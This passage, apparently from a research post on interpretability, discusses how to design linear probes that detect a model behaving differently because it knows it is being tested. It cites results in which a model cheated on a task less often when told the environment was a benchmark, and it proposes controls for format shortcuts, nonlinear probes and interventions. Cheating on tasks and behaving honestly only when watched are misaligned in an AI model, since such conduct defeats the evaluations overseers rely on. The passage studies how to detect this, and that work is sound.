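Suppose that a developer wants a linear probe for this last concept, "knows it is being tested and changes its behaviour for that reason". The first difficulty is the labels. The concept compares what the model did with what it would have done without the awareness, and a single run shows only one of the two. For a given prompt, the effect is

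P(honest, with awareness) − P(honest, with awareness suppressed).

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows this in an experiment without probes. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it notice one.

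If we take those rates at face value, Fable 5.2 was honest in 93% of runs with the added line. In between 27% (34 − 7) and 34% of all runs with the line, it was honest but would have cheated without the line. So the line made the difference in between 29% and 37% of the honest runs. A probe that flagged every run in which the model knew about the test and was honest would be wrong about at least 63% of them.

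Two runs can thus have the same values for "knows it is a test" and "behaves honestly" while only one of them is honest *because* of the test. No decoder can tell the runs apart from those two features alone, just as none can tell which colour goes with which shape from a plain list of colours and shapes. For a decoder to distinguish them, the model would have to represent something more, such as a plan that depends on the test.

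With labels from paired runs, the probe could give any of three results:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on held-out examples | A linear readout predicts the label on data of this kind | Whether it reads the format, awareness, honesty or the link between them, and whether the model uses what it reads |
| At chance | This probe found no usable signal at this layer and token with this training set | Whether the concept is absent, stored nonlinearly, located elsewhere or too faint for the number of examples |
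| Accurate on familiar tests, at chance on others | The probe relies on something specific to the familiar tests | Whether there is a shared direction that the training data failed to isolate |

Results on the simpler concept, awareness alone, are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B generalized across datasets. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that such datasets rarely separate whether a prompt is a test from whether it is formatted like one, and that probes trained on benchmarks failed on free-form prompts.

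*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports how well probes predicted when a model organism would emit a marker. The best of ten had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. One direction built from contrasting prompts had a median of 0.485. It reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems but fell below chance on real user conversations, so a developer who tested it only on the reasoning problems would have thought it worked.

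To narrow these readings, the developer can start by training *component probes*, one for awareness and one for honest behaviour. If the sum of their scores predicts the combined label as well as the combined probe does, the combined probe gives no evidence of a link between the two. If the component probes also fail, a null result from the combined probe is very weak evidence against the link.

*Held-out combinations* test whether a probe depends on format. The developer would collect four groups of prompts, benchmark-style and free-form from both tests and real use, then train the probe on three groups and test it on the fourth. A probe that relies on format should fail when a real user pastes in a multiple-choice question. Passing would rule out format, the shortcut with the best evidence behind it, but not every other shortcut.

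A *nonlinear comparison* needs a small multi-layer probe that uses the same examples, layer, token and pooling as the linear probe. If only the multi-layer probe succeeds, the linear probe has missed information in the activations, though the multi-layer probe, rather than the model, may have combined that information. If both probes succeed on familiar tests and fail on new ones, the linear boundary probably isn't the cause of the failure.

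Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which turn activations into text, are a much more flexible readout than linear probes. Live in the Future reports that they found unspoken awareness of being tested in 26% of coding-benchmark problems, 16% of safety tests about destructive code and under 1% of real conversations. According to *claude knows when youre testing it*, the signal fell when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. That drop is consistent with either real awareness or a response to artificial phrasing, so even this readout needs controls.

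Controls should match the likely shortcuts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts, each with the same task in a test framing and a deployment framing, matched for style and length. Matching removes some shortcuts, but a probe can still rely on wording that mentions a test. By Cover's count, 32 activations are far too few for a good fit to be evidence, so the evidence has to come from the separate test data. One further baseline is a classifier that sees only the prompt's text. Another is the model's own answer when asked, which did as well as the probe on hidden goals.

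The remaining check is *intervention*, which is needed even to define the labels for this concept. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes a method that uses linear probes to find directions for test awareness, then moves the activations toward or away from awareness. This changed the models' safety behaviour, but the effect varied between models, so its size and direction need measuring in each one. The developer can suppress awareness on every prompt and use as positive examples those where behaviour changes more than it does under interventions along random directions. The negative examples should be prompts where the model is just as aware of the test but suppressing that awareness doesn't change its behaviour. A probe that separates these two groups on new kinds of test would be detecting more than awareness.
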